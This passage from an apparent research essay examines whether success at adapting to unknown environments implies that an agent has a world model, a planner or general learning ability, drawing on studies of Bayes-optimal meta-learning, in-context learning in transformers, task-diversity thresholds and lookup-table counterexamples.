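Suppose the robot at the junction knows that the left room contains a battery on 60% of visits. The right room contains one with a fixed probability p that the robot doesn't know, and all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start. The right room is then a *Bernoulli arm* (an option that either succeeds or fails) with a uniform prior. After the robot finds s batteries in n visits to the right room, the probability of a battery on its next visit there is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

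| Results in the right room so far | Probability of a battery next time | Probability that p is above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| One battery | 2/3 | 0.64 |
| One empty room | 1/3 | 0.16 |
| Two batteries | 3/4 | 0.78 |
| One of each, in either order | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| Two empty rooms | 1/4 | 0.06 |

The order of the results does not matter, so the two counts are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the history that keeps everything needed for predicting or acting.

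The robot can't know what it will find, but it can calculate how likely each result is and what it would believe afterwards. Learning then becomes a planning problem. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes Michael Duff's 2002 formulation, the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. Its states are *hyperstates* (s, b), which combine the ordinary state s with a belief b about the environment. The value of a hyperstate satisfies

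V(s, b) = max over a of { r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′, b′) },

where the sum runs over next states s′. The reward r and the probability P are averages over the environments that b allows, and b′ is the belief after observing the move to s′.

The solution assigns an action to every hyperstate and never changes. As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) explains, such a policy adapts to its history in the original problem but depends only on the current state in the new one. The policy explores only as much as raises expected total reward under the prior. If four visits remain and every battery counts equally, trying the right room first yields 2.433 batteries on average, compared with 2.4 for always going left. If only three visits remain, the values are 1.783 and 1.8, so the robot should never try the right room. In either case, the first look yields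 0.1 fewer batteries on average than going left, but a good result is more useful when more visits remain. If the robot does look and finds nothing, it should go left from then on. It has no reason to find out whether p is 0.1 or 0.3, because it would go left either way. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the general rule that optimal exploration reduces uncertainty only when doing so raises expected future reward, so a Bayes-optimal robot may permanently stop looking for the full battery.

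Bayes-optimality could serve as a competence premise, but it requires good performance only on average over the prior. Suppose the robot makes 100 visits in a run and the battery is always in the same room during that run, with a 99% chance that it is the left one. The rule "always go left" then misses only one battery per run on average. An exactly Bayes-optimal policy has to switch doors after finding an empty room, but a policy that is allowed to fall 1% short of optimal doesn't need to learn. The premise therefore supports an inference to learning only if the prior gives enough weight to domains that need different actions.

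Exact solutions are rarely practical. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

### How training on sampled tasks approximates the calculation

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that meta-learning approximates the Bayesian solution without ever calculating a belief. In the simplest case, a network with memory learns to predict:

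1. Draw a task θ from the prior and reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Let the network predict each observation in an episode of that task. Its loss is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened.
3. Repeat this for many tasks and adjust the weights to reduce the average loss.

The network never receives θ. Suppose 600 training episodes each draw p at random and record two visits to the right room. About 300 episodes start with a battery, and about 200 of those have another on the second visit. The network therefore has the lowest loss if it predicts 2/3 after a first battery, which is the Bayesian answer in the table. In general, the observation x follows history h in the training data with probability

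Σ P(θ | h) P(x | θ, h), summed over all tasks θ,

which is the Bayesian prediction. Ortega and colleagues say that the samples are "implicitly filtered according to Bayes' rule". Training has done the inference in advance, so the finished network adapts through its memory while its weights stay fixed.

In prediction, this gives a guarantee for each task. A Bayesian predictor's total excess loss on task θ, compared with a predictor that knows θ, is at most log(1/P(θ)). For a task with a prior probability of one in a thousand, this limit is about ten bits, however long the episode. The guarantee does not extend to action, because the robot sees only the room it enters, whereas a predictor sees every outcome whatever it predicts.

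Training for action is harder because the system's own choices determine what it observes. Ortega and colleagues describe a method in which the network learns to estimate the value of each action. It acts at random at first, then gradually favours the actions with the highest estimates. If this succeeds, the policy has the highest expected reward over the sampled tasks, so it is Bayes-optimal by definition.

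The argument needs three premises:

- *The network can represent the optimum.* Its memory must have enough states to keep apart all the histories that call for different predictions or actions.
- *Training reaches the optimum.* Ortega and colleagues call this a very strong assumption.
- *Test tasks come from the training distribution.* In unfamiliar tasks, or in longer episodes, performance depends on how well the network happens to generalise.

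They also make the structural claim that the memory tracks a sufficient statistic. They trained a network with 20 memory cells on coins of unknown bias, and a plot of its memory states resembled the grid of possible counts of heads and tails. However, training doesn't reward a minimal memory, so the network may keep distinctions it doesn't need.

Meta-learning may also happen unintentionally. A system with finitely many memory states that learns from one endless stream must return to some state repeatedly. These returns divide the stream into segments that act like separate tasks. Ortega and colleagues warn that we can't easily control what a system learns in this way.

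### Can each machine simulate the other?

Ortega and colleagues' main conclusion is that meta-trained systems behave *as if* they had a probabilistic model. Wentworth would not accept that behaviour as evidence of structure. The claim about memory is stronger, and Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 tasks with known Bayesian solutions. In ten tasks, a recurrent network predicts the next value of a random quantity, such as a coin toss, and in the other four it plays a two-armed bandit. Each episode lasts 20 steps. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks for each task, using 10 million steps for prediction and 100 million for bandits.

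The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agents. The networks' behaviour differed early in training and then converged. Networks that had no recurrent memory and received only a few recent observations did much worse. On some tasks, networks without recurrent memory did almost as well when they received observations from the whole episode.

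To compare structure, Mikulik and colleagues treated both agents as *state machines*, which update an internal state after each input and produce outputs from it. Machine M *simulates* machine N if there is a function φ that translates each state of N into a state of M and meets two conditions:

- if both machines receive the same inputs, the translation of N's state is always the state that M is actually in;
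- N in any state gives the same output as M in the translated state.

If each machine simulates the other, they count as computationally equivalent.

Real networks satisfy these conditions only approximately. The researchers trained a small network as φ on 500 episodes and tested it on another 500. *State dissimilarity* is the average squared error of the translated states, and *output dissimilarity* measures how much the outputs change after translation. The recurrent networks' states have 64 dimensions in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, while the Bayes-optimal agents need only two to four. The researchers therefore reduced each network's state to as many dimensions as the Bayesian one, keeping those along which it varied most. This preserved 88% to 97% of the variance in the trained networks.

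The Bayes-optimal machines simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal machines accurately. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks keep more information than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, so the Bayesian machine is in the same state after both, but a network may be in two different states. A function can map both network states to the single Bayesian state, but it can't map that state back to both.

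The method may also explain part of the asymmetry. To put a Bayesian state into a network, the researchers set the few main dimensions and gave the others their average values. If the network's output depends on those other dimensions, the output will be wrong even when the network represents the counts perfectly.

In the bandit tasks, φ could also translate the states of untrained networks into Bayesian ones with little error, often about as well as after training. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network sends almost every history to a different state, so a flexible enough φ can work out the counts from the state. A low state dissimilarity in this direction therefore shows only that the network hasn't lost the relevant information. Evidence that the network *uses* the counts has to come from its outputs.

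Full equivalence wouldn't have shown that the networks plan, either. The Bayes-optimal bandit player in the comparison uses *Gittins indices*, which are scores calculated in advance for every pair of win and loss counts, and picks the arm with the higher score. (These indices are exactly optimal only for endless runs with geometric discounting, so over 20 steps they are an approximation.) The planning happened when the researchers calculated the indices, and during play the player only updates its counts and looks up the scores.

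### Equal rewards, different memories

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the simulation test on a wider range of tasks, including bandits whose arms change over time. They compared two designs with layers of the same size. The ordinary design trains the whole network on reward alone. The predictive design trains the memory only to predict the next observation and reward, and trains a separate part on reward to choose actions based on the memory's contents.

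On most tasks, both designs earned close to the Bayes-optimal reward, but the compressed layer of the predictive networks consistently matched the Bayes-optimal beliefs more closely. Reward doesn't explain the difference, and neither does having a compressed layer, since both designs had one.

The designs also performed differently when the task required deliberate information-gathering. In the "oracle bandit", one of ten arms pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh arm pays at most 1, but the amount reveals which arm pays 5. The best policy pulls the eleventh arm first and then the arm it identifies. Only the predictive networks learned this policy. The ordinary networks learned to pull the eleventh arm first, but they didn't consistently pull the arm it identified afterwards.

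In another task, the agent must choose between a door that hides a treasure, with a reward of 10, and one that hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. It can listen for the tiger, which moves about, at a penalty of 1. The researchers trained the predictive and ordinary networks with listening that was correct 70% of the time, then raised its accuracy to 80% without further training. The predictive networks scored −15.94 on average and the ordinary ones −25.56.

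These results count against inferring a compact belief state from near-optimal reward on the training tasks, because networks with either kind of memory achieved that reward. The difference appeared in an unfamiliar task, so a premise that also requires competence outside the training distribution might exclude the less organised memories. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that uncertainty estimates derived from the memories of ordinary meta-trained agents were overconfident. This is another departure from the Bayesian account, although the approximation used to derive the estimates may have caused some of the overconfidence.

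### Are transformers Bayesian in context?

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, don't have to compress the past into a small memory, because they can use everything in their context at each step. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers, with about 2.7 million weights, on prediction tasks whose answers are known exactly.

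In one task, a hidden code pairs each of 20 symbols with another, and the transformer sees some of the pairs and has to predict the next. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ codes and only 100,000 training examples, so memorising the examples doesn't help. The total variation distance between the transformer's probabilities and the Bayesian ones was 0.027. In the other task, a hidden state changes at random and produces visible symbols, and the distance was 0.018.

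This is strong evidence of Bayesian prediction, but such prediction doesn't require much inner structure. In the code task, the Bayesian answer is to give equal probability to every symbol that hasn't yet appeared as a partner, so excluding used symbols is enough. In the hidden-state task, the transformer has to track a hidden state, but each sequence starts with a label describing the transition probabilities.

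The researchers also gave three types of network 16 pairs of symbols to remember, then asked for the partners of particular symbols. The transformer was always right, and Mamba, a newer recurrent design, was right 97.8% of the time. An LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Mikulik and colleagues used, was right 0.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. Either it couldn't represent the solution or training didn't find it, so at least one of Ortega and colleagues' first two premises failed.

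*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports similar agreement when tasks come from a mixture of families. The transformer's predictions closely matched those of a Bayesian predictor that infers the task family from the examples. With enough examples, they approached those of a Bayesian predictor given the family in advance.

For transformers that choose actions, the evidence is less favourable. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which is trained to name the best action for a task from a record of actions and rewards in that task. Ortega and colleagues had already shown that imitating an expert who knows the task leads to Thompson sampling instead of Bayes-optimal action. In our example, the room on the right is better in 40% of tasks, so a perfect imitator starts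 by going right with probability 0.4, whether one visit remains or a thousand. The Bayes-optimal robot never goes right with three visits left and always does with four.

Chen and colleagues tested two properties that an exact posterior sampler must have:

- *Invariance.* Records with the same sufficient statistics lead to the same action probabilities. The researchers sorted each record by reward, or replaced an arm's rewards with others that had the same average.
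- *The martingale property.* If the system extends the record with results drawn from its own predictions, its action probabilities don't change on average. In our example, a visit to the right room changes the probability that it is better from 0.40 to either 0.64 or 0.16. These are equally likely, so the average is still 0.40.

The researchers ran each test on 5,000 samples in three kinds of bandit. DPT failed every invariance test, with p-values of at most 0.0002. DPT doesn't predict rewards, so for the martingale test they built two variants that do. One, GDPT, learns to predict the next action and reward in the records of an expert such as a Thompson sampler. It failed 78 of 80 martingale tests, although its regret in one kind of bandit closely followed that of Thompson sampling. A redesigned DPT that ignores the order of the record passed the sorting test automatically but still failed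 when they replaced the rewards.

The study shows that a system can have regret similar to a Thompson sampler's without sampling from a posterior. It is weaker evidence of how far the transformers depart from the Bayesian rule, because with 5,000 samples even a very small difference gives a tiny p-value if it is consistent. A record sorted by reward is also unlike almost anything in the training data, so Ortega and colleagues' third premise doesn't hold for it.

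The martingale test seems unsuitable for the other variant, DPT′, which learns to predict the best action and its reward. In tasks where the right room is better, p averages 0.8, so an exact Bayesian version of DPT′ would generate a battery there with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The average after such a visit would be 0.544 instead of 0.40, and even a perfect predictor would fail the test. GDPT doesn't have this problem, so its failures are better evidence.

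### How training determines the use of beliefs

Two systems can hold the same beliefs and still act differently. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) showed this in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* with a task in which a transformer has to identify a hidden target. Before answering, it may query several tools that give noisy clues. The prompt states how reliable each tool is and how much a query costs. A correct answer earns a reward that shrinks as the total cost of the queries rises.

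Some of the transformers learned from this final reward alone, while others received a reward after each step for that step's progress. The researchers compared the trained policies with a Bayes-optimal planner, which considers all possible later queries, and with a rule that looks only one query ahead. They also fitted a linear decoder to read the probabilities of the targets from the activations.

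| Measure, averaged over five training runs | Final reward | Step-by-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the Bayes-optimal planner | 0.043 | 0.219 |
| Distance from the one-step rule | 0.182 | 0.047 |
| Error in the decoded beliefs | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Change in action probabilities when the queries left rise from two to four | 0.187 | 0.021 |

Both kinds of transformer represented the evidence about equally well, but only those trained on the final reward responded much to the number of queries remaining. The change in the last row is 0.204 for the Bayes-optimal planner. The decoding is also more convincing than a low state dissimilarity in a recurrent network, because the same kind of decoder recovered almost nothing from untrained transformers, with an error of 1.0. The pattern recurred in a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion weights that read ordinary English descriptions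 of the tools.

The transformers trained on the final reward acted like planners, but the experiment doesn't establish that they compared plans. A network could act the same way by storing the value of another query for each combination of belief and remaining budget. A rule that looks two queries ahead was also fairly close to the transformers' behaviour, at a distance of 0.081. Wu and colleagues state that their comparison identifies the nearest policy among the candidates, not a unique internal algorithm.

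Changing the training tasks can also produce learners that aren't Bayes-optimal. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) starts from two limitations of Bayes-optimal agents. These agents are neutral about *risk*, because they consider only average reward, and about *ambiguity*, because they treat unknown probabilities as if they were known.

Suppose an agent must choose between a box that certainly pays 0 and one that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent. A risk-averse agent might subtract the variance from the average, which gives the second box a value of −1, and choose the first. If the payments from the second box are unknown, an ambiguity-averse agent values the box at its lowest expected reward under any of several priors, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does. As the agent learns more, the priors converge and its caution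 makes less difference.

Grau-Moya and colleagues made agents sensitive to risk and to ambiguity by changing what they experienced in training. For risk, they added a second player that anticipates the agent's plans. If this player makes the plans more likely to succeed, the agent becomes risk-seeking. For ambiguity, they gave the agent the outputs of several other networks, which tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, and let it learn how to respond to the disagreement. The agent still learns to do well in its training environment, but its behaviour departs from Bayes-optimality when it later acts without the second player or when it treats disagreement as a reason for caution.

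If inferring agent structure required Bayes-optimality, the inference would exclude ambiguity-averse agents, although they adapt to new tasks and may be safer in them. They may even need more internal structure than Bayes-optimal agents, since they have to detect that their knowledge is incomplete as well as act on what they know.

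## Recognising a known task or learning a new one

People use "an unknown environment" for two situations that demand different abilities. An agent may know every domain it could be in but not which one it is in now, or it may be in a domain that nothing has prepared it for.

Let us call a domain *unidentified* if it is on a finite list that designers or training have prepared the system for, but the system isn't told which domain it is in. A domain that is not on the list is *unfamiliar*. Some unfamiliar domains come from the same family as the listed ones, as when a robot that has practised in 1,000 random mazes enters another random maze. Others come from a different family. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual research setting as a single distribution of "distinct but similar" tasks, where the agent must identify the current task's hidden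 dynamics.

### A list of policies and a test

A system that isn't told which domain it is in can store a policy for each possible domain and test which one fits. The door-trying robot does this with two policies, "always left" and "always right", and its test is a single look. With K domains, a robot can follow one stored policy until something unexpected happens, then switch to the next. If a wrong policy always produces a surprise within a fixed number of steps, and mistakes are reversible, the robot switches at most K − 1 times and its regret then stops growing. It therefore satisfies the premise of sublinear regret in every domain on the list without ever working out a policy.

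Now suppose the battery changes rooms after every visit. The door-trying robot settles on one door and keeps missing about half the batteries. A robot that looked for repeating patterns would need only a few visits to find the pattern here.

### Scrambled images

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, separated these abilities by varying the number of training tasks. They started with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each task mixed the pixels with its own random linear map and reassigned the ten labels. A transformer read labelled images from one task and predicted the label of the next image, with its weights fixed during testing. Kirsch and colleagues then compared its last prediction in a sequence with its first, and found three kinds of behaviour as the number of tasks grew:

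- *Task memorisation.* The transformer does well on training tasks from the first image and does not improve.
- *Task identification.* It improves as it reads more examples, but only on training tasks.
- *General learning.* It also improves on new scramblings, including scramblings of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing.

General learning required training on at least 8,192 tasks. After training on scrambled digits, the transformer was given 99 examples of a new task and labelled the next image correctly 74% of the time for digits and 62% for clothing, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy was 19% and 15% on two collections of colour photographs. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 25% on digits. Across designs, the size of a network's memory during use predicted its performance better than the number of its weights did.

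### Regression from a list of slopes

A transformer that improves on new tasks might still be matching them to similar tasks it has stored. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a problem where they could calculate the predictions a transformer would make by such matching. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients, w. The transformer reads up to 16 examples, each pairing an input x with a result y = w·x + noise, and predicts y for each new x. The training tasks are M fixed coefficient lists drawn from a normal distribution.

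The best predictor for the training tasks averages the stored lists, giving list i a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ (y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The best predictor for new tasks is *ridge regression*, which fits coefficients to the examples and shrinks them slightly towards zero.

A case with one coefficient, w, shows the difference. Suppose the stored values are −1 and 1, σ² is 0.25 as in the experiment, and every example has x = 1 and happens to contain no noise. Ridge regression then estimates w as Σxy/(Σx² + 0.25).

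| True coefficient | Examples | Estimate from the stored list | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (on the list) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 1 (on the list) | 16 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| 0.5 (not on the list) | 1 | 0.964 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (not on the list) | 16 | 1.000 | 0.492 |

The list predictor is much faster when the task is on its list, but otherwise more evidence leads it to assign higher probability to a wrong answer.

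With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the list predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, but the effect of additional training depended on whether the number of tasks was above a threshold. Below about 16,000 tasks, more examples per task brought its predictions closer to the list predictor's. Above about 33,000, more examples of the same tasks brought them closer to those of ridge regression, although the list predictor would have had a lower training loss. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

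Results from Raventós and colleagues count against a blurred form of memorising. They tested the transformer on tasks midway between pairs of training tasks. With 32,768 training tasks, it did as well on these as ridge regression. It also beat a list predictor in which they had replaced each stored point with a cloud of the best possible width. The threshold roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of coefficients, whereas the number of stored tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially as coefficients are added.

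### Does general learning last?

Raventós and colleagues extended training to two million steps and saw no return to the list above the threshold. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute that it never returns. They studied regression, classification and a task of predicting balls drawn from urns. They describe a network's predictions as a mixture of the list predictor and the general one, and give the log odds in favour of the list after N training steps as

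γN^(1−α) × (the list's advantage in training loss) − (the list's extra complexity).

The constants γ and α describe how fast training accumulates evidence, and a third constant governs the penalty for complexity. A long list is complicated, so the general predictor wins early. The list fits the training tasks better, so it may win later. The changeover comes at

N\* = (extra complexity / (γ × loss advantage))^(1/(1−α)).

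If α were 0.5, doubling the extra complexity would quadruple the time. More tasks also reduce the list's advantage, because a long enough list makes almost the same predictions as the general method. In the urn experiments, the time before the changeover grew faster than the number of tasks. Even with many tasks, predictions drifted slowly towards the list's. Wurgaft and colleagues allow that the time could approach infinity when the two methods' predictions become nearly identical. Their formula fits well, with a mean R² of 0.97 for regression, but it assumes only two strategies are available.

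Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for two thresholds in the number of tasks used for training. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer learned to identify which chain a sequence came from and use the probabilities it had stored for that chain. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000, it first learned a general method and later replaced it with memorising. Above 7,000, they expect the general method to last. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, since training loss was still falling, but a separate estimate from the share of memorised chains gave about 5,000.

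The thresholds have different causes. The one at 94 chains depends on which strategy develops faster during training. Slowing the development of the general method roughly doubled this threshold, and supplying the identity of the chain raised it tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified model, removing one layer from the part that converts a chain's identity into probabilities cut the limit by a factor of ten.

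Gibson and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that the general method searches the sequence for earlier occurrences of the current state and checks what followed them. The memorising method averages information about all neighbouring pairs into a *task vector* that identifies the chain. When the researchers inserted the vector from chain B into a run on chain A, the network predicted with B's probabilities. But the simplified model could also use task vectors to learn new chains, given a large enough vector and diverse training, so we cannot infer which mechanism a network uses from its ability to learn new chains.

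Studies in other settings found similar results. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that more diverse training narrows the performance gap between old and new tasks, though it makes one type of learner less accurate on the old ones. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a transformer's weights resembled a general learning algorithm when it performed best, but no longer did by the end of training. An evaluator therefore has to test the finished system, because an earlier version may have learned in a way that the finished one does not.

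### Agents that act

The experiments on persistence concern only prediction, but there is evidence that the number of tasks matters for agents too. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) generated decision problems with random dynamics and rewards, and trained a network to output the best action at each step. The network learned new problems from experience when it had trained on at least 10,000 different ones, but with fewer it only recognised problems from its training. The more general agents took longer to adapt, much as ridge regression needs more examples than the list does.

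| Experiment | Tasks | Number at which general learning appears |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues | Scrambled images | 8,192 |
| Raventós and colleagues, larger network | Regression | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | About 94, lasting above about 7,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Random decision problems | 10,000 |

These counts depend on the network and the training, so there is no general threshold of about 10,000. A large count is not enough, either. *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) contains complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 tasks in a grid world, but common methods trained on them still struggled with new, diverse tasks. Wang and colleagues object to many such collections because the tasks differ in appearance or minor goals but share the same basic dynamics.

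It is well established that models can succeed on new tasks from the family they were trained on. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), a one-layer transformer trained on 5,000 random decision problems could improve its policy on 100 new ones. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that transformers trained on chains of either 3 or 10 states had the weight pattern of a standard method for estimating future reward.

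Testing a model on a different family of tasks from those it was trained on is harder. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained language models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. A model had three attempts at each game and earned a reward for every success, so it could benefit from using the first attempt to gather information. They then tested it on mazes and on Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence. A model with 14 billion weights matched OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2 on these games and far outperformed models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is good evidence of transfer, but Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, and the model had already learned from a vast amount of text.

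*METTA* (2026) reports success rates up to about 40 percentage points higher than those of other methods on entire families of tasks absent from training. The new tasks lay close to related training tasks in the system's memory. The paper takes this as a sign of generalisation beyond memorising, but a system that treated each new task as the most similar task in its memory would show the same pattern.

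### Room for 100 policies

What we can infer from good performance depends on how many domains there are compared with how many policies the system could store. Suppose a robot must pass four junctions in a row to reach a battery. Each junction has ten doors, one of which leads onward while the others return the robot to the start. Each domain has its own correct route, so there are 10,000 possible domains, and the robot can store 100 routes.

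The robot first faces 50 domains. Their routes use all ten doors at the first junction and, after each one, five of the doors at the second. The first two doors on a route determine the other two. A robot that has stored the 50 routes and drops those that don't fit its experience finds the battery after at most 13 failed runs, and after 6.5 on average. We can infer from its success that it can distinguish 50 cases, which takes about 5.6 bits of memory, but we have no reason to think that it can construct a route.

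Now the robot faces all 10,000 domains. A robot that can only choose among 100 stored routes succeeds in at most 1% of them. If the robot succeeds in every domain after at most 36 failures, it must be doing something other than choosing among those routes. It could repeat any door that has worked at a junction and otherwise try the next untried one. This takes 18 failures on average, which is slower than the stored list was with 50 domains. Once the robot has learned the route, its memory must distinguish 10,000 cases, which takes about 13.3 bits.

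The limit on failures is essential because blind search can also achieve sublinear regret, as with the 20-bit password. A robot that tried every route from 0000 to 9999 would need only a counter, and would fail about 5,000 times on average. If we allow only 100 failures, a robot that ignores *where* it went wrong can test at most 101 routes. The premise therefore has to limit regret to much less than a robot would incur by trying every possibility.

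The domains must also need different policies. If one policy can do well in up to r domains, 100 stored policies can cover at most 100r domains. The wall-follower does well in every loop-free maze, so adding more of these mazes gives no evidence of learning. In the example, r is 1, so success in all 10,000 domains implies that the robot builds its behaviour from its experience. It does not imply planning, because the door-by-door rule succeeds without predicting results or comparing routes.

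For a real network, we have to estimate how much it can store. Kirsch and colleagues found that the number of tasks an ordinary classifier could fit grew in proportion to its size, which is consistent with earlier work suggesting that each weight stores a roughly constant number of bits. The larger transformer in the regression experiment has about 1.6 million weights, and its 32,768 tasks contain 262,144 coefficients, so it may well have had room for them all when general learning took over. General learning can therefore appear before storage runs out. We can rule out a plain list if a system succeeds in more domains than it could store, but if it succeeds in fewer, it could be using either a list or general learning. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, so we need a larger class of domains to draw the same inference about a larger system.

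### A matter of degree?

The door-by-door robot also relies on the assumption that the correct doors stay the same. If every correct door moved one place to the right after each run, the robot would keep returning to doors that no longer work. We could say that it merely recognises one of 10,000 fixed routes. Ridge regression likewise assumes a linear relationship. No system can learn from experience without assuming some connection between past and future, so the difference between recognising and learning might seem to be only the size of the list.

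Wurgaft and colleagues make a similar point about the word "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues called their transformer non-Bayesian because it departed from the prior over its training tasks, but its predictions were close to Bayesian under a wider prior that covers all coefficients. In these terms, the list predictor and the general predictor follow the same rule with different priors. This description doesn't fit every learner, since Chen and colleagues' transformers failed the tests even though their definition of posterior sampling allows any prior.

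There is no sharp line between recognising a known task and learning a new one, as the objection says, but we can measure the degree to which a system does either by testing it at increasing distances from its training family. The scrambled-image transformer's falling accuracy, from digits to clothing to colour photographs, is one such measurement. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compares learning methods in this way after matching them on how well they had memorised the original problems. When the same problems appeared in a different story, training on reference solutions retained a normalised gain of 3.0%, while learning from examples in the prompt retained 48.6%. The second figure depended heavily on the choice of examples, and with random ones the model did worse than with none. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* warns that what a system learns from a narrow range of tasks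 helps little with entirely new behaviour, and cites a study in which meta-learning did no better than ordinary training on many tasks when tested on Atari games.

We have to know what the training family was to measure distance from it. Raventós and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to divide the text that trains language models into tasks. An evaluator who does not know a system's history can still generate more domains than the system could store, provided that the domains need different policies. Success would then show that the system learns within that family, but it might still rely on fixed assumptions about what the domains have in common, such as doors that stay put.

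## Learners that lack a world model, a planner or goals

To find out which parts of an agent a premise about learning implies, we can look for the simplest systems that satisfy the premise. If one of them has no planner, for example, the premise does not imply a planner. Such systems include a table, a rule that follows signs, a learner with one number per option, and Q-learning.

### A learner written out as a table

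Suppose the robot makes 20 visits to the junction, and each room contains a battery with its own fixed probability, which the robot doesn't know. On each visit it picks one of two doors and gets one of two results, so there are 4^(t−1) possible histories before visit t. For all 20 visits together, the number of histories is

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁹ = 366,503,875,925,

or about 3.7 × 10¹¹. As with any policy, we can write out a deterministic learning algorithm as a table with one row for each of these histories. At one bit per row, the table takes up 46 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. We could even leave out the histories that the algorithm's own choices prevent, and then 1,048,575 rows are enough.

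For those 20 visits, the table meets every premise that the learner meets. It responds to evidence, and it explores, because some rows send the robot to the door it has tried less. But it has no part that estimates a probability, predicts a result or compares two options. So requiring a system to learn over a finite horizon does not exclude lookup tables.

An unbounded horizon does exclude them, because the table has no rows after visit 20. If the robot then keeps to one door, its regret grows in proportion to time, as it would if it committed to a door after any other fixed number of trials. If it starts again from the first row, it repeats the same exploration every 20 visits and incurs regret from it each time.

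A limit on size, such as Altair's length bound, works too. For 134 visits, the full table would have more rows than the universe has atoms, but a much smaller table would pass. Under a prior that treats the rooms as independent, a Bayes-optimal player needs only four counts, the batteries and the empty rooms found behind each door. These counts can take 8,855 combinations over 20 visits and about 14 million over 134. A table of counts is not a pure lookup table, because it gives the same answer to histories that differ only in order. The counts are a compact memory of the evidence, but the robot still looks up its action without predicting anything.

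A tighter size limit might favour a planner. A few lines of code can replace the 8,855 rows by working backwards from the last visit and calculating which door is worth more for each set of counts. If the premise requires exactly optimal play from a very short program, this may be one of the few ways to satisfy it. But the rule "take the door with the better record" is even shorter and loses only part of the reward. Whether a size limit selects planners depends on how close to optimal the system has to be.

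### Environments that keep growing

The 20-visit table also shows that adding domains is not enough to exclude tables. Each pair of battery probabilities defines a separate domain, so there are infinitely many, but the table covers them all because they share the same finite set of histories. New domains help exclude a table only if they include inputs that it doesn't list.

The small theorem from the Dovetail fellowship makes sure that they do. It considers an endless sequence of finite environments E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, each of which contains all the states, transitions and goals of the one before. A policy receives the history, its starting state and its goal. Its performance in Eₙ is

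perf(π, n) = the sum, over all starting states s and goals g in Eₙ, of P(π achieves g from s).

The policy's *robustness* is the rate at which this sum grows with n. A lookup-table policy lists actions for finitely many inputs and takes one default action d for every other input.

The proof that such policies have limited robustness is short. Every input includes the starting state and the goal, and these stay the same throughout a run. A finite table can mention only some finite number C of combinations of starting state and goal. For any other combination, no row ever applies, so the policy takes action d from beginning to end. Therefore

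perf(table, n) ≤ C + perf(always d, n).

However large the table is, its performance grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes the same action.

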